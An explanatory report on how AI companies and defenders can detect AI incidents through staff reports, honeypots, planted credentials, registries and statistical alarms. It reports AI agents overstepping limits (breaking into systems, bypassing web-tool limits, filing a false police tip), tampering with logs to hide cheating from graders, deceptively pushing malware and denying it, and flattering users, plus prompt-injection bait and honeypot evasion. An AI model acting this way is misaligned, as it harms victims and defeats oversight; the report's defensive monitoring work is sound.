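Staff reports like theirs can arrive at once or weeks late, and they cover a very small share of what agents do. Their great advantage is that people can notice things nobody has written a rule for. The fourth of Anthropic's attacks also came to light by accident, when people at the company found the transcripts while preparing a file for outsiders. False alarms are probably common, because agents do many odd things for mundane reasons, and a team that has had several reports dismissed may stop making them. As far as OpenAI's published account shows, its May observation went to no one with authority over the tests. An employee's report needs the same route to the on-call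 responder as an automated alert, and the same half-hour limit would be a sensible start.

### Linked accounts, and two cases at Anthropic

A cluster of accounts that appear to belong together can be a sign that outsiders are misusing a model. To find these clusters, the company compares payment details, network addresses, times of use and the content of requests. Suppose a fraud ring makes 3,000 calls in a weekend, spread evenly across 60 accounts. Each account makes 50 calls, which is normal for a small business, but if 20 of the accounts share a payment card, the company can count them as one customer making 1,000 calls. The comparison can run every few minutes or once a day, and it covers only use of the company's own service. Universities, offices and resellers produce false clusters because many unrelated people there share a network or a bill.

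Anthropic's best-known case of this sort is the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company attributed to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. At the peak, it made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could match. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It attributed the detection to the sustained nature of the attack but did not say which signal came first. It then took ten days to establish the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts and notified victims as it identified them.

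Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the attacks it had already disclosed.

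Anthropic found these cases in its own evaluations and internal use. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police has the clearest dates. Anthropic found it in its test logs after 72 days. The company's search of 481 million transcripts, published on 9 September, had found no further case as serious as the four attacks, and an invented tip in a web form would not have been that serious. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

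That criticism is fair, although few of the usual signals would have helped. On a network monitor, the tip would have looked like an ordinary visit to a public website by an agent that was supposed to browse. No account's permissions changed, no other agent took part and the run may have been short. Only a check that took the form's purpose into account could have caught the problem. The company could also have kept the test off government sites or required approval for every form, though requiring approval would have made many browsing tests useless.

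The contrast with 2025 probably arose mainly because Anthropic expected trouble from its customers and not from its own tests. It was already searching customer traffic for hostile use, and the hackers' activity stood out because it was fast and prolonged, while a single form in an internal test was neither. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* shows a similar division, with sandboxes as the main safeguard during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers do. Both the Hugging Face attack and the police tip happened during testing, when a company that trusts its sandbox has little reason to watch what comes out of it.

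The comparison may make the 2025 detection look better than it was. The attackers had already got into several organisations, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the detection delay because the campaign's start date isn't public. Publication was also slower, taking about two months from first suspicion to public report, compared with 11 days for the police tip.

### Records the agent cannot change

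Several monitors can provide only one source of information if they all read the same transcript. A second model that reviews an agent's written reasoning may repeat the first model's mistake, and so may a human who reads it later, as the Mythos 5 case showed. At least one signal should therefore come from a record that the agent did not write and cannot alter.

Agents may interfere with records. OpenAI found that models connected with the Hugging Face attack had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not notice that they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders or monitors ultimately saw. The agents were quite open about these attempts in their reasoning, so monitoring the reasoning would have been useful here, but it would be unwise to count on later models being as open.

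Network and identity logs are the obvious second source of warning signals, provided that the company keeps them where its agents have no access. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents obtained access tokens for the cloud services that store its secrets and manage identities and permissions. An intruder with such tokens may also be able to reach the monitoring system, so that system should have its own credentials and storage, and preferably a separate team to run it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and now calls for overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that agents may attack the controls themselves.

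A cloud provider's bill can serve as an independent record. If it charges for more machines or network traffic than the transcripts account for, the transcripts are incomplete. A daily bill is far too slow for catching an attack that takes hours, but it takes almost no effort to check and might reveal a gap in coverage that a faster monitor has had for months.

Independent logs still reveal little about why an agent did something. The network alert of 27 June showed only that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. With no other evidence, responders might have spent days looking for a human intruder. The agent's own record is valuable for explaining an incident, but a company should be able to detect the incident without it.

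## Warning signals from victims, decoys and shared internet services

The victims of an AI incident may notice it before the company running the AI does, because the damage happens on their machines or to their money and they don't assume the activity is part of a test. Hugging Face, for example, recognised the July 2026 attack about a week before OpenAI did. In September, researchers were still linking more attacks to OpenAI's agents, according to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026).

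Some incidents can be detected only if the people affected tell the company, the police or a journalist. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs to search. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people.

However, outsiders usually see only a small part of an incident and may not know that AI is involved. Most of the methods below therefore collect many small observations in one place.

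### Unused internet addresses

Some organisations own large blocks of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from faulty equipment or from programs searching the internet for targets. Researchers measured the spread of computer worms partly by recording this traffic.

Suppose a program picks addresses at random and researchers monitor a fraction *f* of all addresses. Each probe misses the monitored block with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* probes all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so

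chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A block of 16.8 million addresses is 1/256 of the older address system, IPv4, so *f* is about 0.4%. The chance of a hit is 32% after 100 probes and 95% after 766, which a single infected machine sending ten probes a second would send in 77 seconds. With a block of only 65,536 addresses, a 95% chance requires about 196,000 probes, and the same machine would need five and a half hours to send them. But the formula counts probes from all infected machines together, so 100 such machines would reach that number in just over three minutes.

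One hit means little because these blocks receive stray traffic all the time. A sudden rise in the number of different senders looking for the same service is a much better sign of a spreading program.

The method fails when attackers choose their targets. If an attacker works from a list of real companies, none of the probes can land on an unused address, so *f* in the formula is zero and the chance of a hit is zero however large *n* becomes. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face targeted a particular company. Instructions that spread through messages or shared files don't reach random addresses either. Agents make researching each victim less work, so the share of attacks that unused addresses can reveal will probably fall.

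### Decoys and planted credentials

An unused address that never replies records only the first contact. A decoy system, usually called a honeypot, imitates a working service and records everything a visitor does. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that decoys have a false-alarm rate near zero because they have no legitimate users.

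That is roughly true of a decoy deep inside a company's network. On the open internet, uninvited visitors are too common for each one to count as an incident. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says visitors discover a new sensor in its decoy network, MadPot, within about 90 seconds. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy AI model servers that the security company Vectoral launched in late October. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available, and about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. With public decoys, the useful signal is a change in the number of visitors or in what they try to do.

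Several recent decoys imitate servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The security company GreyNoise ran three in 2025. One was open to anyone, one required a key, and one had a key that GreyNoise had exposed on purpose. According to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), none recorded an attack designed for MCP.

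By the following summer that had changed. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes activity on an unprotected MCP decoy between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 exploited the server. Those 24 ran 628 commands, and 19 of them looked for credentials. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few sources, two or three busy attackers could account for much of the rise. Attackers also used three stolen credentials against a live AWS account, in two cases to run AI models at the account holder's expense.

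Other decoys recorded attempts to turn AI tools against their owners. The security company Sekoia ran a fake server for building AI applications. An attacker stole the server's credentials and then tried to misuse its agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an attacker wrote false tool descriptions containing hidden instructions into one of AWS's decoys, apparently to practise for later.

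A planted credential is a smaller and cheaper decoy. A company puts a fake password or key among the real ones and raises an alarm if anybody uses it. The formula for unused addresses can roughly estimate how well this works. In the separate attack on OpenAI's research network on 19 July 2026, agents read 956 secrets stored there. If one secret in 200 had been fake and the agents had chosen at random, they would have had a more than 99% chance of reading at least one fake. An intruder who took a single credential at random would have had a 0.5% chance.

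The decisive step in the Hugging Face attack was the use of one stolen credential that gave the agents administrator rights across several clusters. A fake credential that looked like the most powerful one in the store might have caught this, but fakes scattered evenly among the real credentials probably would not have. The alarm also has to fire when someone reads or tests the fake, not only when an employee happens to check the log.

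Decoys inside a network may work particularly well against AI attackers. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity in which AI models often fell for decoys. AI attacks were also strongest at breaking in and weaker at the later stages, when attackers would encounter internal decoys.

### Telling AI agents from people and scripts

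A defender can cut off an intruder without knowing whether it is a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent. Knowing which it is helps the defender anticipate what comes next, because an agent can adapt to obstacles, as a person can, and attack hundreds of other targets at once, as a script can.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried to count AI agents by hiding instructions in the text that its decoy displayed. A language model might obey them, while scripts don't understand them and people would find them odd. The researchers also timed the replies, since a model answers faster than a person. They called a visitor a potential agent if it followed the instructions, and a confirmed agent if it also replied as quickly as a model would.

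| Date | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, preliminary | 813,202 | 6 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 16.6 million | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The first row comes from the 2024 paper *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the second from Palisade Research's project website of the same name, and the third from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The decoy recorded more than four million further attempts between the last two dates but detected no more agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force, but note that the decoy mostly attracted opportunistic searches for easy targets.

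A more worrying explanation for a flat count is that newer models ignore the bait. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found hidden instructions unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and the instructions also alert the agent that it is in a hostile environment. If the test becomes less sensitive each time developers make their models more resistant, a flat count can hide a growing number of agents.

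AWS relied on behaviour instead. In the case Faisal describes, a visitor asked an MCP decoy for its list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that appeared to return cloud credentials. It had tested the credentials and opened a second connection within ten seconds. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. It tried five ways of copying out fake data and switched whenever one failed.

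AWS reasoned that a person would have needed much longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script would not normally be able to use them. It was only moderately confident that the visitor was an autonomous agent, because a carefully written script could have been as fast. That caution seems justified, since a third of a second, the best-known number from the case, is quick even for many language models and fits a script at least as well as an agent. The visitor's changes of method after each failure are better evidence of an agent.

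In a smaller but similar case described on daily.dev, a visitor sent 58 requests over 19 minutes through the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched between three kinds of software, found fake credentials in the comments of a web page, changed strategy midway and worked in bursts with a distinctive rhythm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that pauses at each important decision may be waiting for a human to approve the next step.

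Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the model behind each agent. Visitors to their decoys get valuable-looking keys only after completing some administrative steps. One decoy, an MCP server, requires the visitor to name the model it runs on and to write several entries for a log of planned changes. Agents often give false names, usually those of retired models. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs, and ignoring names on a list of common false ones raised this to 89%. When the name was no use, the researchers compared the agent's writing with samples from known models.

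Together, the two methods identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate set of tests, based for example on how long a visitor waits for a reply before giving up, identified the surrounding software from four candidates in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to lie about their identity, the agents' style still gave useful clues. The researchers ran these tests in the laboratory and wrote the agents' tasks, so accuracy against real attackers is probably lower.

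The most promising use for detecting an incident is to connect separate events. If 40 companies each report one visit to a decoy, investigators need to know whether the visits came from 40 curious people or one campaign. A sudden run of visits with the same unusual combination of model and software would be worth following up by telephone, though a match would not prove that a single attacker was responsible, since thousands of people use the same products.

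A decoy that records no activity is weak evidence that nothing is happening, because agents can learn to avoid decoys and can disguise themselves. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised freely available decoy software 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues, compared with 19% without them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found features for avoiding detection in every open-source web agent it examined.

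### Package registries and cloud providers

Programmers publish and download shared code through package registries. A registry's operator can see an unusual upload and count how many machines install it, which neither the author of the code nor any single victim can do. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package during one of Anthropic's tests, 15 outside systems installed it, and the registry's operator was in a position to connect all 15 installations.

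Automated scans of new packages take minutes and cover every upload, but they look mainly for known tricks, while people can notice other things. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real software project and invented people to press for its approval. According to a summary on Willison's website, a suspicious outsider ran the code in a sandbox, which briefly gave the agent access to that sandbox. The outsider then warned the project: "This PR [pull request, a proposed change] should not be merged, it contains malware!" The agent denied this.

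One careful volunteer caught a problem that the test's own safeguards had missed. Relying on volunteers would be rash, because most projects have few of them and an agent can send proposals to thousands of projects. The hosting service could help by prioritizing such warnings when several projects complain about similar code or about accounts created at the same time.

Cloud providers can see stolen keys being used across many customers. If someone steals keys from 50 companies and uses them all to run AI models, each company sees a strange charge, perhaps at the end of the month, but the provider can see 50 accounts start the same activity from the same few addresses within an hour. A provider can also check whether a known visitor to a decoy appears in its customers' traffic. Providers have to rely mostly on connection, permission and billing data, because privacy rules and contracts limit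 what they may read. If attackers spread their work over several providers, each one sees less, so the providers would need to share what they find.

### Outage reports, complaints and the flattering GPT-4o

Websites such as Downdetector collect reports from people who can't use an online service and compare the number with what is usual for that time of day. This method often detects an outage before the company's own status page shows it, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation. It can reveal an AI incident that stops a service, such as a swarm of agents overloading a website. But the reports give little information about the cause, and people often blame the wrong company when a network that many services share breaks down.

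An AI model can give harmful answers without causing an outage. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model agreed with users and praised their ideas even when the ideas were plainly bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon posted examples of the flattery online. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

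Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and gave the update to a small share of users. Both sets of results looked good, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, and the trial measured whether users liked the model. Most people enjoy compliments, so the flattery improved the trial results. OpenAI had also begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse for the same reason.

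A staged release helps only if someone measures the thing that goes wrong. One better signal came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway because the numbers were favourable. It made the same kind of mistake with the message board a year later, when it gave too little weight to a few people who had seen something odd.

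Public complaints revealed the fault because it was so widespread. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one complaint per 100,000 users would have produced 5,000 complaints. At that rate, a fault affecting a few hundred people would produce none.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to harm. In August 2025, many users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that others had mocked in April. The content of complaints is more useful. In April, people posted the model's answers, which anyone at OpenAI could compare within minutes with the old version's answers to the same questions. A company could do this routinely by taking a random sample of complaints after each update and replaying the conversations that users agree to share.

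### Choosing sentinel sites

No organisation can watch every registry, decoy and complaint form, so it has to pick a few. Epidemiologists have tested a way of picking people who fall ill early. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) followed 744 Harvard students during the influenza outbreak of autumn 2009. They had chosen 319 of the students at random, and the other 425 were friends whom those students had named.

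The outbreak progressed 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). Named friends tend to have more contacts than average, because popular people are named more often, so they tend to be exposed to an infection sooner. A difference between the groups was statistically detectable on day 16, which was 46 days before new cases peaked.

The two-week lead comes from diagnoses by medical staff. Based on self-reported symptoms, which were much more common, the lead was only about three days. Popular students may simply have gone to the doctor sooner. The study also covers one outbreak at one university, so the principle is better established than the length of the lead.

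The method is useful mainly because it doesn't require a map of the network. Suppose nine agents exchange files only with a tenth. An investigator who picks one of the ten at random finds the central agent one time in ten, but moving from the chosen agent to one of its contacts raises that to nine times in ten. A company could take 100 random agent sessions, list the servers, files and tools that each one used, and monitor those that come up most often.

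At OpenAI, that list would almost certainly have included the package server where agents left notes for each other. Other candidates are shared memory files, popular MCP servers, issue trackers for widely used software and social networks for agents. Like the popular students, each of these has many contacts.

But the direction of contact matters more for agents than for students, because influenza passes both ways between friends, while influence between agents may pass only one way. The best sentinel sites are therefore those that many agents write to. A page of instructions that a thousand agents read and none can edit is a dangerous place for an attacker to plant something, but monitoring it would never reveal a behaviour that starts among the readers. In the *Corrupting Ties* experiments, bias hardly spread from the outer agents to the centre, so a monitor at the centre would have detected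 almost nothing.

The Harvard study covered about four months, so if its two-week lead scaled with the length of an outbreak, the lead would be about five hours in a two-day outbreak. That would be useful if the site's alerts reached somebody within minutes, but not if somebody reviewed them only once a day. A well-connected site gives no lead when a faulty update reaches every agent at once. In that case, a company would do better to watch a small group with unusually varied tasks, which is likely to run into the fault quickly.

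Decoys for outside attackers should be placed near what those attackers would look for first, since they don't pick up their behaviour from the sites they visit. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoys near large clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that had escaped human control would need computing power and money to keep running, and these are the obvious places to get them. This is speculative, but the decoys would also attract ordinary thieves, so they would be useful even if the argument is wrong.

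Every sentinel site needs a record from a quiet period for comparison. Vectoral's decoys went online in late October 2026, when attacks were already increasing, so their 426,832 requests can't show how large the increase was. A sentinel site also gives a distorted picture of the total. Early in the outbreak, the share of Christakis and Fowler's popular students who were ill would have overstated the share in the whole university.

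### The surge in attacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Three official sources reported signs of it, at very different speeds.

Japan's privacy regulator had the earliest of these figures. Organisations there must by law report certain data breaches, and the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from under seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but organisations don't have to establish this to report them, which is partly why the count could rise so quickly. France's early funeral figures had the same advantage, because undertakers didn't have to give the cause of death.

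On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the centre dated the rise from September and thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been attacking critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

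AWS's decoys may have shown the rise sooner than any of them. According to Faisal, attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software on MadPot's sensors rose about ninefold, from about 680,000 between January and March 2026 to 6.2 million between July and September. Attempts against other technologies rose by 80%, so a larger decoy network can't explain most of the increase unless AWS added mainly decoys that imitate AI software. The median time for an attack on AI software to reach a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

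| Source | What it observed | When the rise was in its data | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS decoys | Attempts to exploit AI software | By 30 September | 3 December |
| Japan's privacy regulator | Reported breaches by unauthorised access | By 16 October | By November |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | AI-assisted attacks | From September | 24 November |
| FBI | AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure | From October or earlier | 5 December |

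The period covered by Japan's figures ended 39 days before the British notice and 50 days before the American one. If the rise began at the start of September, the British notice came 12 weeks later. Both agencies were advising a whole country and had reason to confirm first that AI was involved, which breach counts can't establish. Still, 12 weeks is a long delay when attacks take minutes, and a provisional notice in October could have given the same advice about basic security.

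The decoy counts would have justified a closer look in the summer, but probably not a public warning, because they were not clear evidence of the coming surge. The MCP decoy in OffSeq's summary had become much busier by mid-July, and GreyNoise had found nothing similar the previous year. However, these decoys recorded attacks on AI software, while the official notices concern attacks carried out with AI. The two overlap, since some attackers used illicitly resold access to models, according to the British centre, and stolen keys are one source of such access. But either could increase without the other. Attacks on AI software could rise, for example, because more companies had installed AI software with known flaws.

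Databases of news reports were less useful for timing. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 177 reported attacks involving AI from the start of 2026 to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 the year before. According to the site, these counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, and only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have two or more independent publishers. The database is a good record of how the kinds of attack are changing, but it includes an attack only after somebody has detected it, investigated it and published a report.

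Most of the delay in the autumn seems to have come after the data was collected. AWS had the third-quarter figures on 30 September and published them nine weeks later, around its annual conference. Attackers would learn little from weekly totals of attacks on decoys, broken down by type of software, because they already know what they are attacking. They would also learn little from weekly counts of breach reports. If AWS and the Japanese regulator had both published such figures, other agencies could have compared them by mid-October.

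## Turning noisy signals into an alarm

Suppose an AI company runs 10 million agent sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Every day the company gets 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

A second detector of the same quality would greatly reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If the company acts only on sessions that both detectors flag, it still catches 81 of the 100 harmful sessions (0.9 × 0.9), and false alarms fall to about 10 (0.001 × 0.001 × 10 million), so nearly nine in ten alarms are real.

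However, two detectors rarely make unrelated mistakes. Almost any monitor is likely to flag security research, mass deletions and repeated login failures, so when one detector wrongly flags a harmless session, another is more likely to do the same. The table shows the effect of this correlation, where 0 means the detectors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
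|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both flag, correlation 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both flag, correlation 0.1 | 82 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Both flag, correlation 1 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Either flags, correlation 0 | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two detectors' mistakes multiplies the false alarms by a hundred, because the second detector wrongly flags one in ten of the first detector's false alarms instead of one in a thousand. A company can easily check for this correlation by running the second detector on 1,000 false alarms that its reviewers have already closed. If the mistakes are unrelated, the detector should flag about one of the 1,000. If it flags 100, the company needs a detector that uses a different kind of record, such as network logs instead of transcripts.

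Judging every session separately also wastes information, because the harmful sessions of one incident tend to come close together. Hugging Face found the July intrusion by connecting events that were each too minor to escalate. The simplest way to use this clustering is to count flags over time, but that doesn't work if the detector raises too many false alarms. If all 100 harmful sessions belong to a new incident, the single detector's daily total rises from about 10,000 to 10,090, and chance often moves that total by 100. If two unrelated detectors must both flag a session, the total rises from about 10 to 91, far more than chance would explain.

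### Thresholds, moving baselines and cumulative sums

A fixed threshold raises an alarm whenever a count reaches a set limit. Suppose a monitor normally produces ten flags an hour, scattered at random, and the team sets the limit at 20. Chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in 290 hours, or every 12 days. If an incident raises the average to 15 flags an hour, the count reaches 20 in only one hour out of eight, so the alarm takes about eight hours to go off.

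Statisticians call this method a Shewhart chart, and factories have long used it for quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a given rate of false alarms, the method gives the best chance of noticing a change at the moment it happens. It suits an incident that is enormous from the start. For smaller changes it wastes information, because it uses only the latest observation.

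A fixed limit also requires a stable normal level, which many data sources don't have. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which CDC has used as a standard since September 2001, calculates a new limit every day from recent data. Its simplest version, C1, raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. C2 does the same but leaves a two-day gap between those seven days and today. C3 adds up the excesses of the last three days, so several moderately high days can trigger an alarm together.

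The gap in C2 keeps the first days of an incident out of the baseline. Suppose a count has grown steadily by 10% a day for more than nine days. Today's count is only 2.1 standard deviations above the C1 baseline, because the baseline has been rising too, and C1 triggers no alarm for as long as the growth continues. The same count is 3.6 standard deviations above the older C2 baseline, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

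EARS needs only about a week of data, but it can raise many false alarms. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of it, C1 and C2, on simulated data modelled on England's health records. On days without an added outbreak, C1 wrongly raised an alarm 8% of the time and C2 17% of the time. A method that England already used for weekly data, which draws on several years of records, did so 2% of the time. England monitored over 12,000 data series a day, so these rates would mean roughly 900 false alarms a day from C1, 2,000 from C2 and 230 from the English method. The comparison may be unfair to EARS, since the researchers ran it on seven-day totals. In the same study, a second English method, designed for daily counts, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the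 most accurate method.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for an incident:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation)

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the observation's probability during an incident divided by its probability in normal operation. It is positive if the observation is more probable during an incident and negative if it is less probable. The alarm goes off when the running total of these ratios reaches a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would make it very negative and delay the alarm when an incident began.

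The monitor with ten flags in a normal hour and 15 during an incident produces random counts, for which the log-likelihood ratio of an hour with *x* flags is *x* × ln(15/10) − (15 − 10), or about 0.405*x* − 5. Thirteen or more flags are evidence of an incident, and 12 or fewer are evidence against one. In the series below, the incident begins in hour 5 and the threshold is 5.7.

| Hour | Flags | Evidence from this hour | Cumulative sum |
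|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | +1.08 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 17 | +1.89 | 2.97 |
| 7 | 13 | +0.27 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 16 | +1.49 | 4.73 |
| 9 | 15 | +1.08 | 5.82 (alarm) |

The slightly high count in hour 2 has no lasting effect because the low count that follows cancels it out. After the incident starts, every hour adds a little evidence, and the alarm goes off in the fifth hour. No count in the series comes near the fixed limit of 20.

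The threshold of 5.7 makes the comparison with the fixed limit fair. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that the average time to a false alarm is at least *e* raised to the power of the threshold. Here that minimum is about 300 hours, roughly the same as for the fixed limit.

### How much delay a quieter alarm costs

If a team allows one false alarm per γ observations on average, the shortest average delay that any method can achieve is approximately

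delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where D is the average evidence that one observation provides during an incident. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how strongly an observation separates an incident from normal operation. The formula has a simple explanation, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives: the team has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises the alarm, and each observation supplies D units. The cumulative sum comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare, provided that the team knows what the counts look like both in normal operation and during an incident.

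| Average flags an hour during the incident (normally 10) | Evidence per hour (D) | Delay with one false alarm per 300 hours | Delay with one per 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.19 | 30 hours | 43 hours |
| 15 | 1.08 | 5.3 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 20 | 3.86 | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only 40%, which is worthwhile if each false alarm takes up hours of a responder's time. A better detector would help even more. If a team could remove enough irrelevant flags that the incident doubled the count instead of raising it by a fifth, the delay would fall from 30 hours to an hour and a half.

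Detection delay depends on the number of observations, so more frequent checks can shorten it. In an example by Xie and colleagues, a cumulative sum takes 60 observations to detect a shift too small to see on a graph. That is two months with daily data and one second with 60 readings a second. But the extra readings have to contain new information. If a team splits its hourly count into 60 one-minute counts, each provides a sixtieth of the evidence, and the only time saved is the wait until the end of the hour.

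A language model's text supplies evidence very quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the cumulative sum to detect when a model starts making things up, and estimates that each token after that point provides about 3.5 units of evidence. If one false alarm is allowed per million tokens, the minimum delay is about four tokens. But at that rate, a company with ten million sessions a day of 10,000 tokens each would get 100,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to ten a day would mean allowing only one per ten billion tokens, and the minimum delay would still be under seven tokens. A real detector would be slower, because the estimate rests on a simplified statistical model of the text.

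### The record of syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance, which France took up after the 2003 heat wave, applies such methods to data that exist before doctors confirm a diagnosis. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists visits to emergency rooms, absences from school and work, sales of non-prescription medicines and calls to nurse hotlines. American cities and federal agencies invested heavily in these systems after the anthrax attacks of 2001, hoping to detect a biological attack before doctors recognised the disease.

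New York's system had a poor record with local outbreaks. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed its alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of the 236 alarms, 98 concerned the whole city and 138 a particular hospital or neighbourhood. Investigators could not link any of the 138 local alarms to an outbreak, and the system detected none of the 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that the health department learned of by other means in the same period.

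In 36 of the 49 outbreaks, few or none of the patients went to an emergency room, so no statistical method could have found those outbreaks in emergency-room data. Other outbreaks did not stand out in the data because some patients went to hospitals outside the system or came in over several weeks. In two outbreaks, hospital staff recorded a whole group under a label such as "school incident", which the software did not recognise as an illness.

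One outbreak at a primary school affected 150 children, and 65 of them went to the same emergency room. A doctor there reported it that day. The hospital was not part of the system, so Balter and colleagues later added its records and ran the analysis again. The software found a cluster of diarrhoea in the school's neighbourhood, with six cases where it expected 0.2. But 24 of the 138 earlier local alarms had been larger, and the department would probably not have investigated this one. The software had also counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately, which split one strong signal into two weak ones. Looking at more age groups and combinations of symptoms would have made the outbreak stand out, but it would also have added 296 alarms a year.

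Investigating an alarm was also slow. After a citywide rise in vomiting and diarrhoea in mid-February 2004, the department sent out 20 sample kits and got samples from ten children. Laboratory results pointing to norovirus arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm.

The system was better at large events. Three quarters of the citywide alarms came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. At tense times, such as the 2004 Republican convention, officials took reassurance from data showing that the city's emergency rooms were not filling up. The best argument for watching such data is Milwaukee's 1993 disaster, when a parasite contaminated the drinking water. The health department discovered it through widespread absences and a surge in sales of diarrhoea medicine. Later analyses suggested that such data could have shown outbreaks from contaminated water weeks before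 anyone noticed them.

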